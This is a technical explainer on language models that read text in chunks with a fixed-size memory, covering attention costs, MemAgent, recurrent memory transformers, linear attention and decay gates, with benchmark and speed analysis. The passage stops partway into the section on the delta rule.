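# Fixed-size memory in language models that read text in chunks: linear cost and lost information

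## From a growing context to a memory of fixed size

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Most current models are transformers, which store information about every word they have read, so they have more to store and search as the text gets longer. Some systems instead read a text in chunks and carry a fixed-size memory from each chunk to the next, which makes the computation proportional to the length of the text. However, this memory, such as a few vectors or a page of notes, has to represent everything read so far, and the system cannot recover what the memory leaves out without rereading the source.

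### Full attention and what it stores

Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own output. Some developers advertise windows of a million tokens. However, *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models on texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and found that the length they could use effectively was typically shorter than the length claimed.

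Inside the window, a transformer relates tokens to each other by *full attention*. Each layer of the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the keys like index entries. To process token $t$, the layer compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values $v_i$ with those weights:

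$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Token 1,000 needs 1,000 comparisons and token 100,000 needs 100,000, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total.

Storage grows more slowly than computation, which grows with the square of the text's length. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when later tokens arrive, so the model saves them in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again. Every new token adds the same amount to this cache, so doubling the text doubles the cache. A naive implementation also stores the whole table of comparison scores, which does grow with the square of the length. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) gives an algorithm that computes exactly the same result without storing the table, though the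 computation is still quadratic. Even proportional growth is a problem in practice. *Periscope* (2026) reports that for long texts the cache becomes larger than the model's weights. The model also has to search the whole cache again for each token it writes.

### The update loop

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the transformer as keeping a memory bank of the past, and gives a memory of fixed length as the common choice for texts of arbitrary length. The systems in question here all share one loop. Cut the text into *chunks* $c_1, \dots, c_K$ of at most $C$ tokens each, start from an empty memory $m_0$, and repeat

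$$m_k = U(m_{k-1}, c_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

$U$ is the *update*, the step that turns the old memory and the new chunk into the new memory. After the last chunk, the model answers from $m_K$ and the question alone. The model can still use full attention within a chunk, but only the memory passes from one chunk to the next, and its size $M$ is the same after chunk 3 as after chunk 3,000. So if two different texts produce the same memory, the model has no basis for answering any question about them differently.

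The memory can be a *vector memory*, made of numbers inside the network. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) attached 10 memory vectors to each chunk of 500 tokens, ran the chunk and vectors through the network together, and passed the 10 updated vectors on to the next chunk. Nobody can read such a memory directly, but because it consists of numbers, ordinary training can adjust what goes into it.

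The memory can also be a *text memory*, a written note that the model reads and rewrites at each chunk. *MEMAGENT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this with a note of about 1,000 tokens and chunks of 5,000 tokens. In one example, the question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk mentions a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, and the model writes that down in case it matters. The second chunk holds nothing relevant, and the model keeps its note. The third contains an article naming the director, Adriana Trigiani, and another placing her in Greenwich Village. The model adds both facts to the note, which still mentions the songwriting team, and later answers correctly.

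This example illustrates the mechanism well but is a fairly easy test of it. Both relevant facts were in the same chunk, so the memory never had to retain one until the model read the other in a later chunk.

### Where the idea comes from

Fixed-size memories are older than transformers. Recurrent neural networks, the standard tool for text before 2017, carry a state of fixed size from word to word, and the LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) added gates that control what the state takes in and keeps. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites a measurement that LSTM language models used only about 200 words of context on average. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and connects all positions directly. At the time this seemed to need little computation, since self-attention takes less than a recurrent layer as long as the text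 has fewer tokens than a token's vector has entries. That was usually true of the single sentences that translation systems handled, but it is not true of a book. *Transformer-XL* brought back a form of recurrence by letting each segment attend to saved internal states of the segments before it. This store has a preset length and drops its oldest entries, so it resembles a sliding window more than a summary. States that compress the whole past returned in the 2020s with linear attention (which adds each token into a matrix of fixed size), memory vectors, and the architectures RWKV and Mamba. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) surveys this revival. Models trained to write their memory as text came last, and by October 2026 *MemDuet* (Song, Jing and colleagues, 2026) listed several successors to MemAgent besides its own method.

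### When the question arrives

The difficulty of the task depends greatly on whether the update has access to the question, which the loop above does not show.

If the model has the question $q$ while it reads, the update is $m_k = U(m_{k-1}, c_k, q)$, and the memory only needs to hold what bears on $q$. If someone wants the notice period in a 300-page contract, one line of notes is enough, and the model is right to discard the rest. MemAgent works this way, and Song and colleagues state that their system has the query throughout its reading. The question helps less when the answer depends on several facts. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) points out that a fact may have to survive many rewrites before its connection to the question becomes visible. If Trigiani's biography had come fifty chunks before the article on her film, the model would have had little reason to write it down, apart from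 the words "New York City", which also got the Swedish songwriters into the notes.

Now suppose the model receives the question only after reading the text. Its memory then has to retain whatever a question might ask about. Bulatov and colleagues test a small version of this, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then receives one randomly chosen key and must return its value. Since any key might come up, the memory has to retain every pair. The same holds for a system that reads a report once and then takes questions about it. The system could instead reread the report for each question, which is easier on the memory because the question is known before reading, but requires a full pass each time.

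In plain language modelling, the task is to predict each next token, with no question to answer. Dai and colleagues write the probability of a text as a product, $P(x) = \prod_t P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before $x_t$. A model with a fixed memory replaces everything before the current chunk with $m_{k-1}$. Every token then tests the memory a little, but most of these tests are easy because nearby words usually narrow down the next one considerably. A model could therefore predict well on average while losing most of the distant details that a reader might ask about. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) repeat a related warning in *LongBench* that perplexity, the usual score for next-token prediction, may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks.

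Good results when a model has the question while writing its memory are weak evidence of how well it would do if it had to write the memory without the question. Good next-token prediction is weak evidence of how well it would do in either case.

### The tests

In a *needle test*, the model must find one fact planted in a long, irrelevant text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) typically plants a sentence assigning a "magic number" to some word among essays or repeated filler sentences, then asks for the number at the end. Harder variants plant several needles and ask for one or all of them. RULER also includes other tasks, such as tracing a chain of variable assignments and finding the most frequent words in a list. Almost all of the 17 models tested scored nearly perfectly on the plain needle test, but only about half performed satisfactorily across the 13 RULER tasks at 32,000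 tokens, a length claimed for all of them. Those models are long out of date, but the results are still a reason for caution about needle scores, because a model that can find a needle may fail at tasks that require other uses of the text.

The position of the question matters more for fixed memories than for full attention, where the needle's key and value are still in the cache when the question arrives. Yu and colleagues run three of RULER's needle tests, but MemAgent receives the question with every chunk, so it has to recognise one short string, copy it into memory, and preserve it through later rewrites. The same tests are considerably harder for a model that gets the question only after reading the text.

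*Multi-hop questions* need two or more facts from different places. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. The dataset has about 113,000 questions, which paid workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In a hand-checked sample, 42% of the questions required finding a linking entity like Yorke before the second step. Others ask for a comparison, such as whether two bands come from the same country. The team estimates that about 92% of the questions in the development set are actually multi-hop.

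Yu and colleagues built *RULER-HQA* by applying RULER's method to HotpotQA. They surround the articles relevant to each question with others from the same dataset, so the text can be any length. The shortest version has fifty articles, or about 7,000 tokens, and the longest has 3.5 million tokens. (The paper gives 6,400 as the largest number of articles, but at 140 tokens each, that is enough only for the 896,000-token version. The longest would need about 25,000.) With chunks of 5,000 tokens, the model updates its memory twice for the shortest version and around 700 times for the longest. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

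Two details affect how reliable the scores are. Models can answer many HotpotQA questions from what they learned in training, without reading anything. Yu and colleagues removed such questions from their training data, about half of the 80,000, and prepared the test questions in a similar way. The test set is also small. With 128 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between systems at a single length means very little. A consistent gap across many lengths is more informative, but less than it seems if the same questions are used at each length.

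*LongBench* is closer to ordinary use. Bai and colleagues assembled 21 datasets in English and Chinese, covering questions about one document or several, summaries, learning from examples, code completion and some synthetic tasks. For the English multi-hop questions, they took whole Wikipedia articles, added distracting ones up to a maximum length, and shuffled the order. Relevant information is much denser than in RULER-HQA, so the model has more to choose between when it updates its memory. But the texts are short by current standards. The English ones average 6,711 words, or about 9,000 tokens, which MemAgent reads in two chunks. In Qasper, a set of questions about research papers that Yu and colleagues include in their evaluation, the average text has 3,619 words and fits into a single chunk, so it hardly tests what survives repeated updates.

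## Why the cost grows linearly with the length of the text

When a model reads a text in chunks with a fixed-size memory, the amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the storage the computer needs while it runs stays constant. However, people often wait longer for an answer. The fixed memory saves arithmetic and storage on longer texts, but it saves nothing on a text of only one or two chunks.

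### Counting comparisons

With full attention, token $i$ needs $i$ comparisons, so a text of $N$ tokens needs

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2} \approx \frac{N^2}{2}$$

comparisons in each layer. A model that reads in chunks takes $N/C$ steps instead. In each step it runs full attention over a window that holds the chunk, the memory, and $h$ further tokens for the question, the instructions and whatever the model writes. Each step therefore needs about $(C+M+h)^2/2$ comparisons, and the whole text needs

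$$\frac{N}{C}\cdot\frac{(C+M+h)^2}{2} = \frac{N\,(C+M+h)^2}{2C}.$$

$N$ now appears only in the number of steps, so twice the text takes twice the computation. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling in *MemOCR*, which presents a system that turns a model's notes into an image. Computation still grows with the square of the window size, so a large memory requires a lot of it. The linear growth depends on $M$ staying fixed. If the memory had to grow in proportion to the text, computation would grow quadratically at best, with chunks that grew along with the memory, and cubically with chunks of a fixed size.

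Peak storage depends on $C+M+h$, not on $N$, because the model needs a key-value cache only for the current window and can discard it after each step.

### MemAgent's numbers

The longest test for MemAgent has $N$ = 3.5 million tokens, which makes 700 steps with chunks of 5,000. Yu and colleagues allow 1,024 tokens each for the question, the memory and the output, and their cost estimate adds 200 for instructions. The output of an update is the new memory, so one step handles

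$$1{,}024 + 200 + 5{,}000 + 1{,}024 + 1{,}024 = 8{,}272 \text{ tokens.}$$

The 8,272 tokens processed per step slightly exceed the 8,192-token window used in training because the 200 is a round figure. Over 700 steps, the model processes 5.8 million tokens, or 1.65 times the length of the text. It makes about 24 billion comparisons per layer, while full attention would make 6.1 trillion, about 256 times as many. Setting the two formulas equal shows that both methods make the same number of comparisons when the text is $8{,}272^2/5{,}000$, or about 13,700, tokens long.

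The estimate by Yu and colleagues is lower because it counts the 1,024-token memory only once, although each step reads an old memory and writes a new one. This gives 7,248 tokens per step instead of 8,272, and 23% fewer comparisons. The cost grows linearly under either estimate. The 8,272 figure is closer to the maximum for a step than to the typical length, since HotpotQA questions are only a sentence or two long and the memory does not always use all 1,024 tokens.

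Comparisons are only part of the arithmetic. Every token also passes through the model's weights, which takes roughly two operations per weight, however many tokens came before it. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two models that Yu and colleagues trained, has about 6.5 billion weights outside its vocabulary tables. For a model of that shape, passing one token through the weights takes as much arithmetic as comparing it with about 32,000 earlier tokens. MemAgent passes 5.8 million tokens through the weights, while full attention passes only 3.5 million. Including this arithmetic reduces MemAgent's advantage at 3.5 million tokens from 256-fold to about 30-fold and raises the break-even length to around 56,000 tokens.

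The table shows what full attention needs as a multiple of what MemAgent needs, by these formulas.

| Length of text | Comparisons | All arithmetic | Peak cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 9.4 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 1 million tokens | 73 | 9 | 120 |
| 3.5 million tokens | 256 | 30 | 420 |

The last column may matter most in practice. In Qwen2.5-7B the cache takes about 57 kilobytes per token at the usual 16-bit precision, so 3.5 million tokens need about 200 gigabytes. An H100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), has 80 gigabytes of memory. The cache for MemAgent's window takes about half a gigabyte.

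### Choosing the chunk size

Write $a = M + h$ for everything in the window except the chunk, which is 3,272 tokens in MemAgent's case. The part of the attention cost that depends on $C$ is

$$\frac{(C+a)^2}{C} = C + 2a + \frac{a^2}{C}.$$

With small chunks the last term dominates, because the model processes its memory and instructions again for every few tokens of new text. With large chunks the first term dominates, because each token is compared with more tokens in its own chunk. The derivative, $1 - a^2/C^2$, is zero at $C = a$, so the total reaches its minimum of $2aN$ comparisons when the chunk is as long as the rest of the window. Doubling or halving that chunk length adds only 12.5% to the total, and MemAgent's 5,000-token chunks bring it within 5% of the minimum.

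The cost of passing tokens through the weights pushes towards larger chunks. The model processes $N(1 + a/C)$ tokens altogether, a number that keeps falling as $C$ grows. If passing one token through the weights costs as much as $p$ comparisons, the total is smallest at

$$C = \sqrt{a^2 + 2pa}.$$

With $p$ = 32,000 and $a$ = 3,272, this gives chunks of about 15,000 tokens, three times MemAgent's.

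A model may not be able to use chunks that long. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tests a system in which many copies of a small model each read one chunk. No memory passes between the copies, so the test isolates the effect of chunk length on reading fairly well. Average accuracy on HotpotQA questions was 84.6% with chunks of 4,096 tokens, 83.6% with 16,384 and 80.3% with 131,072. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens therefore lowers accuracy by about a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A model with a recurrent memory might even gain from this change, since it would rewrite its memory fewer times.

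Shorter chunks with a larger memory do not seem to help. Yu and colleagues tried chunks of 1,928 tokens with a memory of 4,096, which keeps the sum of the two constant. The average score on LongBench questions fell from 51.0 to 48.5 for their larger model and from 48.2 to 45.3 for the smaller one, and the number of steps rose by a factor of 2.6. Practice has been moving towards longer chunks. *PI-Mem* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B but 15,000 with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

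### Why the wait can be longer

This arithmetic does not measure how long an answer takes. Step $k$ needs the memory from step $k-1$, so the steps for one text have to run in order, and adding more GPUs does not reduce the number of sequential steps. Within each step, the model can read the whole chunk in parallel but has to write the memory one token at a time. At 1,024 tokens per memory, 700 steps can mean writing about 717,000 tokens one after another.

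Li and colleagues compared the speed of MemAgent with that of the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, given the full text at once. Both ran on a single H100. The times below are in seconds per text. In the full-text case, the model answered directly.

| Length of text | Full text, one at a time | MemAgent, one at a time | Full text, 32 at a time | MemAgent, 32 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 6 | 113 | 9 | 10 |
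| 224,000 | 18 | 223 | 28 | 20 |
| 448,000 | 52 | 439 | 93 | 37 |
| 896,000 | 185 | 876 | out of memory | 75 |

Running alone, MemAgent takes about a second per thousand tokens at every length in the table, consistent with the derivation. But at 896,000 tokens it is still almost five times slower than the model with full context. MemAgent probably spends most of its time writing notes. On a text of 7,000 tokens, the model with full context takes 1.2 seconds to answer directly and 12.3 seconds if it writes out its reasoning first, while MemAgent takes 10.6 seconds.

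MemAgent compares better with full context when the GPU processes many texts together, because it can then write the next token of 32 different notes at once. It becomes faster than full context somewhere between 112,000 and 224,000 tokens, and it still runs at 896,000, where the full-context runs exhaust the GPU's memory. However, Li and colleagues compute the time per text by dividing the total time by the number of texts. If 32 texts are in progress and one finishes every 75 seconds on average, each takes about 40 minutes from start to finish, compared with under 15 minutes when it runs alone. Batching therefore helps someone processing an archive but delays the answer for someone waiting on a single text.

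The comparison also somewhat understates MemAgent's advantage over an ordinary transformer. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 layers with a fixed-size state and only 8 with full attention (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026, *ReplaySSM*), so its "full context" runs need much less computation than an ordinary transformer's. The speedups Liu and colleagues measured at 3.6 million tokens fit this explanation. They imply that MemAgent is about 7 times faster than full context with Qwen2.5-7B, which uses full attention in every layer, but only 2.8 times faster with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which does not. (The newer model may also write longer notes, up to 4,096 tokens, which would slow MemAgent down.) Even the factor of 7 is well below the 30 expected from arithmetic alone.

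Linear growth in arithmetic also doesn't guarantee linear growth in running time. Shi and colleagues measured MemAgent with 32 parallel threads. It averaged 8.5 seconds per question for texts of 10,000 tokens, 43.6 seconds for 30,000 and 244 seconds for 100,000. Ten times the text took about 29 times as long, although they call the growth near-linear. The notes may have grown longer as the memory filled up, or the threads may have competed for the hardware, but the measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

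Some designs reduce the number of steps that must run one after another. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts*, a 2025 paper, covers networks where every layer has its own vector memory. In these networks, layer 5 of one chunk needs only layer 4 of the same chunk and the layer-5 memory from the previous chunk, so while layer 5 works on chunk 10, layer 4 can already work on chunk 11. For 700 chunks and 28 layers, this cuts the number of successive layer computations from 19,600 to 727 without changing the result. The method doesn't work for written notes, because the model finishes a note only after every layer has processed its last token. GRU-Mem, a variant of MemAgent, skips updates for chunks without evidence and can stop early, but its remaining updates still run in sequence. Li and colleagues read all chunks in parallel, which takes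 78 seconds at 896,000 tokens, but their method has to go through the text again in every round.

### The second question

MemAgent selects its notes to answer one question, so a new question about the same text requires another full pass. Full attention avoids this if the text comes before the question, because a system can save the text's key-value cache and process only the new question and its answer.

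By the estimate above, reading 3.5 million tokens once with full attention takes as much arithmetic as about 30 MemAgent passes. MemAgent therefore loses its advantage in arithmetic after roughly 30 questions, provided that the 200-gigabyte cache from full attention is kept. At 128,000 tokens the ratio is only 1.6, and full attention takes less total arithmetic from the second question on.

### Reading and writing the state at every token

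Vector memories in the form of matrices have a different hidden overhead, which is data movement. When a model with linear attention reads a given text, a chunkwise algorithm lets it store the matrix only at chunk boundaries. When the model writes, it has to load the matrix from the GPU's main memory for every token, change it slightly, and store it again. The amount of data moved per token does not grow with the text, but it is large, and the GPU does very little arithmetic on it. Liou and colleagues count about 0.6 arithmetic operations per byte moved, while an H100 needs about 20 to keep even its ordinary arithmetic units busy. Serving many users together does not improve this ratio, because each user has a separate matrix.

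Their main example is Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B, a hybrid model, in which some layers use a fixed-size state and others use full attention. Each of its 40 fixed-state layers holds 4 mebibytes (MiB) per text, as much as one attention layer's cache holds for 8,192 tokens. The model reads and writes each state at every step but only reads the cache, and it has five times as many fixed-state layers as attention layers. The states therefore require more data movement than the caches until the text reaches $8{,}192 \times 2 \times 5$, or about 82,000 tokens. In measurements with 256 texts in progress, the fixed-state layers took the largest share of the time per token up to a text length of about 100,000 tokens.

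ReplaySSM, a method that first appeared in a blog post in June 2026 and then in the October paper by Liou and colleagues, removes most of the writing. In the simplest case, each new token shrinks the old state by a factor $\alpha$ and adds a product of two vectors, $v k^\top$. After $h$ tokens (here a count of recent tokens, not the prompt length), the state is

$$S_h = \gamma_{1:h}\, S_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{h} \gamma_{j+1:h}\, v_j k_j^\top,$$

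where $\gamma_{i:j}$ is the product of the factors from token $i$ to token $j$. The system can therefore leave $S_0$ where it is, keep the recent vectors in a small buffer, and compute each output from the two together. Every 16 tokens it folds the buffer into the state and writes the result back. The outputs are the same apart from floating-point differences. The system still reads the state 16 times in this period but writes it once instead of 16 times, which brings the traffic down to 58% for Nemotron, buffer included. A longer buffer would save more writes but would itself take longer to read.

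With 256 texts in progress, ReplaySSM made the whole step of writing a token 1.20 to 1.47 times faster across four hybrid models. With a single text, it was 1 to 4% slower, because moving the state is not the bottleneck there. The buffer also makes it easy to undo recent tokens, which helps in speculative decoding, where a fast drafter proposes several tokens ahead and the main model rejects some of them. A conventional system has to save a copy of the state for every proposed token, because it has no quick way to remove a token from a state. ReplaySSM drops the rejected entries from its buffer, and at 512 texts it produced about twice as many tokens per second as conventional speculative decoding.

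*SketchSSM* (2026) points out that the model still has to read its whole stored state for every new token, because each token brings a new query. One way to make each read less demanding is to store the state with fewer bits. *LeapQuant* (September 2026) uses 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

Rounding the state after every token greatly reduces accuracy, because each update starts from a state that already contains the earlier rounding errors. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-9B scores 87.9% with a 32-bit state but 7.1% when the state is rounded to 8 bits after every token. Rounding only once every 16 tokens, with a buffer like ReplaySSM's, raises the score to 82.4%. *LeapQuant* recovers the remaining lost accuracy by storing the largest patterns in the state separately at higher precision and evening out the scale of the rest. It averaged 84.4% over 12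 combinations of model and task, against 84.0% for 32-bit states.

State traffic fell by a factor of 3.4. The linear-attention computation ran 2.05 to 3.70 times faster on average, depending on the GPU and the type of layer, and complete runs had 1.51 times the throughput. Part of the throughput gain comes from the smaller states taking up less memory, which lets the GPU work on more texts at once.

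## Memory held in vectors and matrices

The simplest way to give a transformer a fixed-size memory is to pass it a few extra vectors and let training determine what goes into them. Most current designs instead use a matrix and update it by a formula, so one can calculate how much storing one item distorts another. Many newer models differ mainly in this formula.

### Memory vectors passed between chunks

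The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), mentioned earlier for its 10 memory vectors, leaves the transformer itself unchanged. In a model that writes text, each position can attend only to earlier positions. Memory vectors at the start of a chunk therefore cannot take in anything from the chunk, and the chunk's tokens cannot read memory vectors at its end. Bulatov and colleagues solved this by putting a copy of the memory at both ends. If $X_k$ stands for the token vectors of chunk $k$, one step is

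$$[\,r_k,\; Y_k,\; m_k\,] = \mathrm{Transformer}\big([\,m_{k-1},\; X_k,\; m_{k-1}\,]\big).$$

The tokens read the old memory from the front copy. The back copy attends to everything in the chunk, and its output $m_k$ becomes the memory for the next chunk. The model makes its predictions from $Y_k$ and discards $r_k$. Models such as BERT, in which every position attends in both directions, need only one copy.

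The hard part is training. Suppose a fact appears in chunk 1 and the question in chunk 7. The only sign that the model should have stored the fact is a wrong answer six chunks later, so training has to trace the error $L$ back through every memory in between:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_6}\cdot\frac{\partial m_6}{\partial m_5}\cdots\frac{\partial m_2}{\partial m_1}.$$

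This is called backpropagation through time. The computer has to keep the intermediate results of all seven chunks or compute them again, so training takes more storage or computation with every chunk, even though the memory stays small. The original RMT experiments traced errors through at most four earlier chunks. *Beyond Attention* (Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) reached seven with a curriculum, training the model on one-chunk versions of a task until it had learned them, then adding a second chunk, and so on.

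They then tested a BERT model trained this way on up to 4,096 chunks of 499 tokens, or just over two million tokens. This was a record at the time, when GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens and Claude 100,000. They hid one or two simple facts, such as "Daniel went back to the hallway", in unrelated text and asked the model about them at the end. The model remained accurate even at the longest lengths, though less so when the answer depended on two facts.

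The question came last, which normally makes the task much harder. But the facts all came from bAbI, a set of artificial stories with very uniform sentences, so the model had learned in training what kind of sentence would matter. The model also chose its answer from a fixed list. The experiment is good evidence that a learned memory can keep a few bits of information through thousands of updates, but it did not test how much the memory can hold.

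On ordinary text the gains were smaller. GPT-2 predicted scientific papers better with two memory vectors than without them, especially at the start of a chunk, where it would otherwise have had no context. Giving it the preceding text itself helped more. In another experiment, a model wrote mathematical proofs after reading a long list of lemmas, and training on four or more chunks did not improve its predictions on longer sequences. Bulatov and colleagues suspect that the memory mostly carried the first half of a lemma split by a chunk boundary, which let the model predict the second half. This fits the earlier point that nearby text matters most in next-token prediction.

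### A matrix in every layer

A few vectors can hold only a little information, and everything carried from one chunk to the next has to pass through them. *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) kept RMT's memory vectors but added a matrix to each layer. After each chunk, the layer turns its memory vectors into keys and values and stores them in the matrix. It then uses queries from the next chunk's tokens to retrieve the stored information. This system, ARMT, stored more key-value pairs than RMT, and more than Mamba with a memory of the same size. After training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, it answered single-fact questions with 79.9% accuracy in texts of 50 million tokens. The facts were again bAbI sentences, so the same reservations apply.

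In a more realistic test in July 2026, Kuzmin, Rodkin and colleagues (*Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory*) added ARMT to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model with a 32,000-token window, and restricted its attention to chunks of 1,024 tokens. One task was to predict the types of variables in long programs. After both models were fine-tuned, ARMT got 74.9% right on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, and the ordinary model got 79.7%. Between 32,000 and 65,000 tokens, ARMT scored 74.1% and the ordinary model 46.3%, but the comparison is uneven because the ordinary model saw only a truncated text. The tests also put the question before the text, which makes the task easier for a fixed-size memory.

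The matrices were unnecessary in most layers. A version with matrices in only 5 of the 26 layers did better overall than the full version, and scored 80.1% on the longest inputs. A plausible reason is that each added matrix disturbs a network that had already learned to work without one.

Infini-attention goes further and stores every token's key and value in the matrix, without summarising the chunk in a few vectors first. In each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, combine two results:

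$$A = g\,A_{\text{memory}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{local}}.$$

$A_{\text{local}}$ comes from full attention within the chunk, $A_{\text{memory}}$ comes from the matrix, and the gate $g$ is a value between 0 and 1 learned in training. After 400 steps of fine-tuning on 5,000-token examples, a one-billion-parameter model retrieved a number hidden anywhere in a million tokens with 94 to 100% accuracy, depending on the number's position and the update rule. Without this fine-tuning, it scored below 10% unless the number was near the end. The surrounding text was a few repeated sentences, so the hidden number was almost the only new information the matrix had to store.

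Later attempts went badly. Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) reports that the gates started at 0.5 and barely moved during training, because the learning rate that suited the rest of the model was far too low for them. Raising the learning rate, and removing a penalty that pulled the gates back towards 0.5, let their values spread out. A small model then began to reproduce text from earlier chunks, but retrieval was still unreliable and got worse the more often the model compressed its memory.

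Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, found a similar decline in a 300-million-parameter model. At 4,096 tokens, the model found a needle in the middle of the text 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the same architecture without the matrix. At 16,384 tokens, it found needles only at the very start of the text, 45% of the time compared with 14% without the matrix. The training was poorly suited to testing the memory, since the median document had 418 tokens and a chunk had 1,024, so most documents fit in one chunk and did not need the memory. Both models also missed nearly every needle at the very end of texts of 4,096 tokens or more, where local attention should have been enough, so the memory does not account for all their failures.

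The two attempts show that a model with a matrix memory may not learn to use it. They don't refute the million-token result, because neither repeated the original training.

### Writing to a matrix and reading from it

*Linear attention* uses a matrix as the layer's entire record of the past. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, as full attention does. It then adds the product of the value and the key to a matrix $S$:

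$$S_t = v_t k_t^\top + S_{t-1}.$$

To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by the query:

$$o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_t).$$

If keys have $d_k$ entries and values $d_v$, the matrix has $d_v \times d_k$ entries, however long the text is. The result is a weighted sum of values, as in full attention, but each weight is a plain dot product and not an exponential scaled so that the weights sum to one. This change is what makes a fixed size possible. The sum of all $v_i k_i^\top$ doesn't involve the query, so the layer can add it up before it has any query to answer. In terms of matrices for the whole text, it computes $Q(K^\top V)$ and not $(QK^\top)V$. Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Sequence Accumulation and Beyond*, give the saving as a reduction from order $N^2d$ to order $Nd^2$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. (They and several others write the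 matrix the other way round, with keys as rows.)

Here is a small example with single numbers as values. The layer stores the value 1 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then the value 2 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The memory is

$$S = 1\cdot(1,\,0) + 2\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.2,\;1.6).$$

Reading with the first key returns 2.2 when it should return 1. Reading with the second returns $2.2\times0.6 + 1.6\times0.8 = 2.6$ when it should return 2. Each read contains the right value plus the other value times the overlap between the keys:

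$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j) \qquad \text{for keys of length 1.}$$

The second term is *interference*. It disappears when the keys are all at right angles to each other, but a space with $d_k$ dimensions has room for only $d_k$ such directions, so a memory with more keys than that must have some that overlap. Two keys pointing in random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions. If the memory holds 1,000 items whose values are 1 or −1 at random, these overlaps add up to interference of about $\sqrt{1000/128}$, or 2.8, in a typical read, on top of a correct value of size 1. Trained keys are not random, so the actual interference can be larger or smaller.

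Full attention avoids most of this because exponentials exaggerate differences between scores. Suppose the query points along the first key and is long enough for the two scores to be 10 and 6. The weights are then 0.982 and 0.018, and the read returns 1.018. Linear attention can also scale its weights to sum to one, by keeping a running sum $z$ of the keys and dividing by $z \cdot q$, as Infini-attention does. In the example, the two reads then return 1.375 and 1.625. These are weighted averages of the stored values, but each still mixes the two items heavily.

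### Letting old items fade

The simplest way to limit interference is to forget. Many models multiply the matrix by a *decay gate* before each write:

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad 0 < \gamma_t < 1.$$

With $\gamma_t = 0.5$ at the second write in the example, the memory becomes $(1.7, 1.6)$. The second key now returns 2.3, closer to the correct 2 than before. The first key returns 1.7, of which only 0.5 comes from the value stored there and 1.2 from the newer item. Decay makes old items interfere less with new ones, but new items still interfere with old ones as much as before.

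Decay also affects relevant and irrelevant items alike. A constant factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of an item after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. Keeping half of it after 100,000 tokens would require a factor of 0.999993. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against relying on decay in long texts. If the gates stay near one, the matrix retains almost everything and interference builds up, while lower values make the beginning of the text fade.

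RetNet scales its memory by a fixed factor at each step, while Mamba-2 computes a new factor from each token, so it can keep its memory nearly intact through one passage and clear it at the next. GLA (gated linear attention) and RWKV-6 compute a separate factor for each entry of the key, so some parts of the memory can fade quickly while others persist.

Mamba arrived at this rule from a different direction. It is a state-space model, a type of model that engineers use to describe systems changing continuously over time. Left alone, its state shrinks at a rate $a$, and each token acts on it for a time $\Delta_t$ that the network chooses:

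$$S_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\, S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t^\top.$$

This is linear attention with decay, with $x_t$ as the value and $B_t$ as the key. A larger $\Delta_t$ clears more of the old state and writes the new token more strongly. The original Mamba uses many decay rates within a layer, while Mamba-2 uses one per head, so it matches the formula above exactly.

### The delta rule

The *delta rule* looks up what the memory already returns for a key and stores only the difference:

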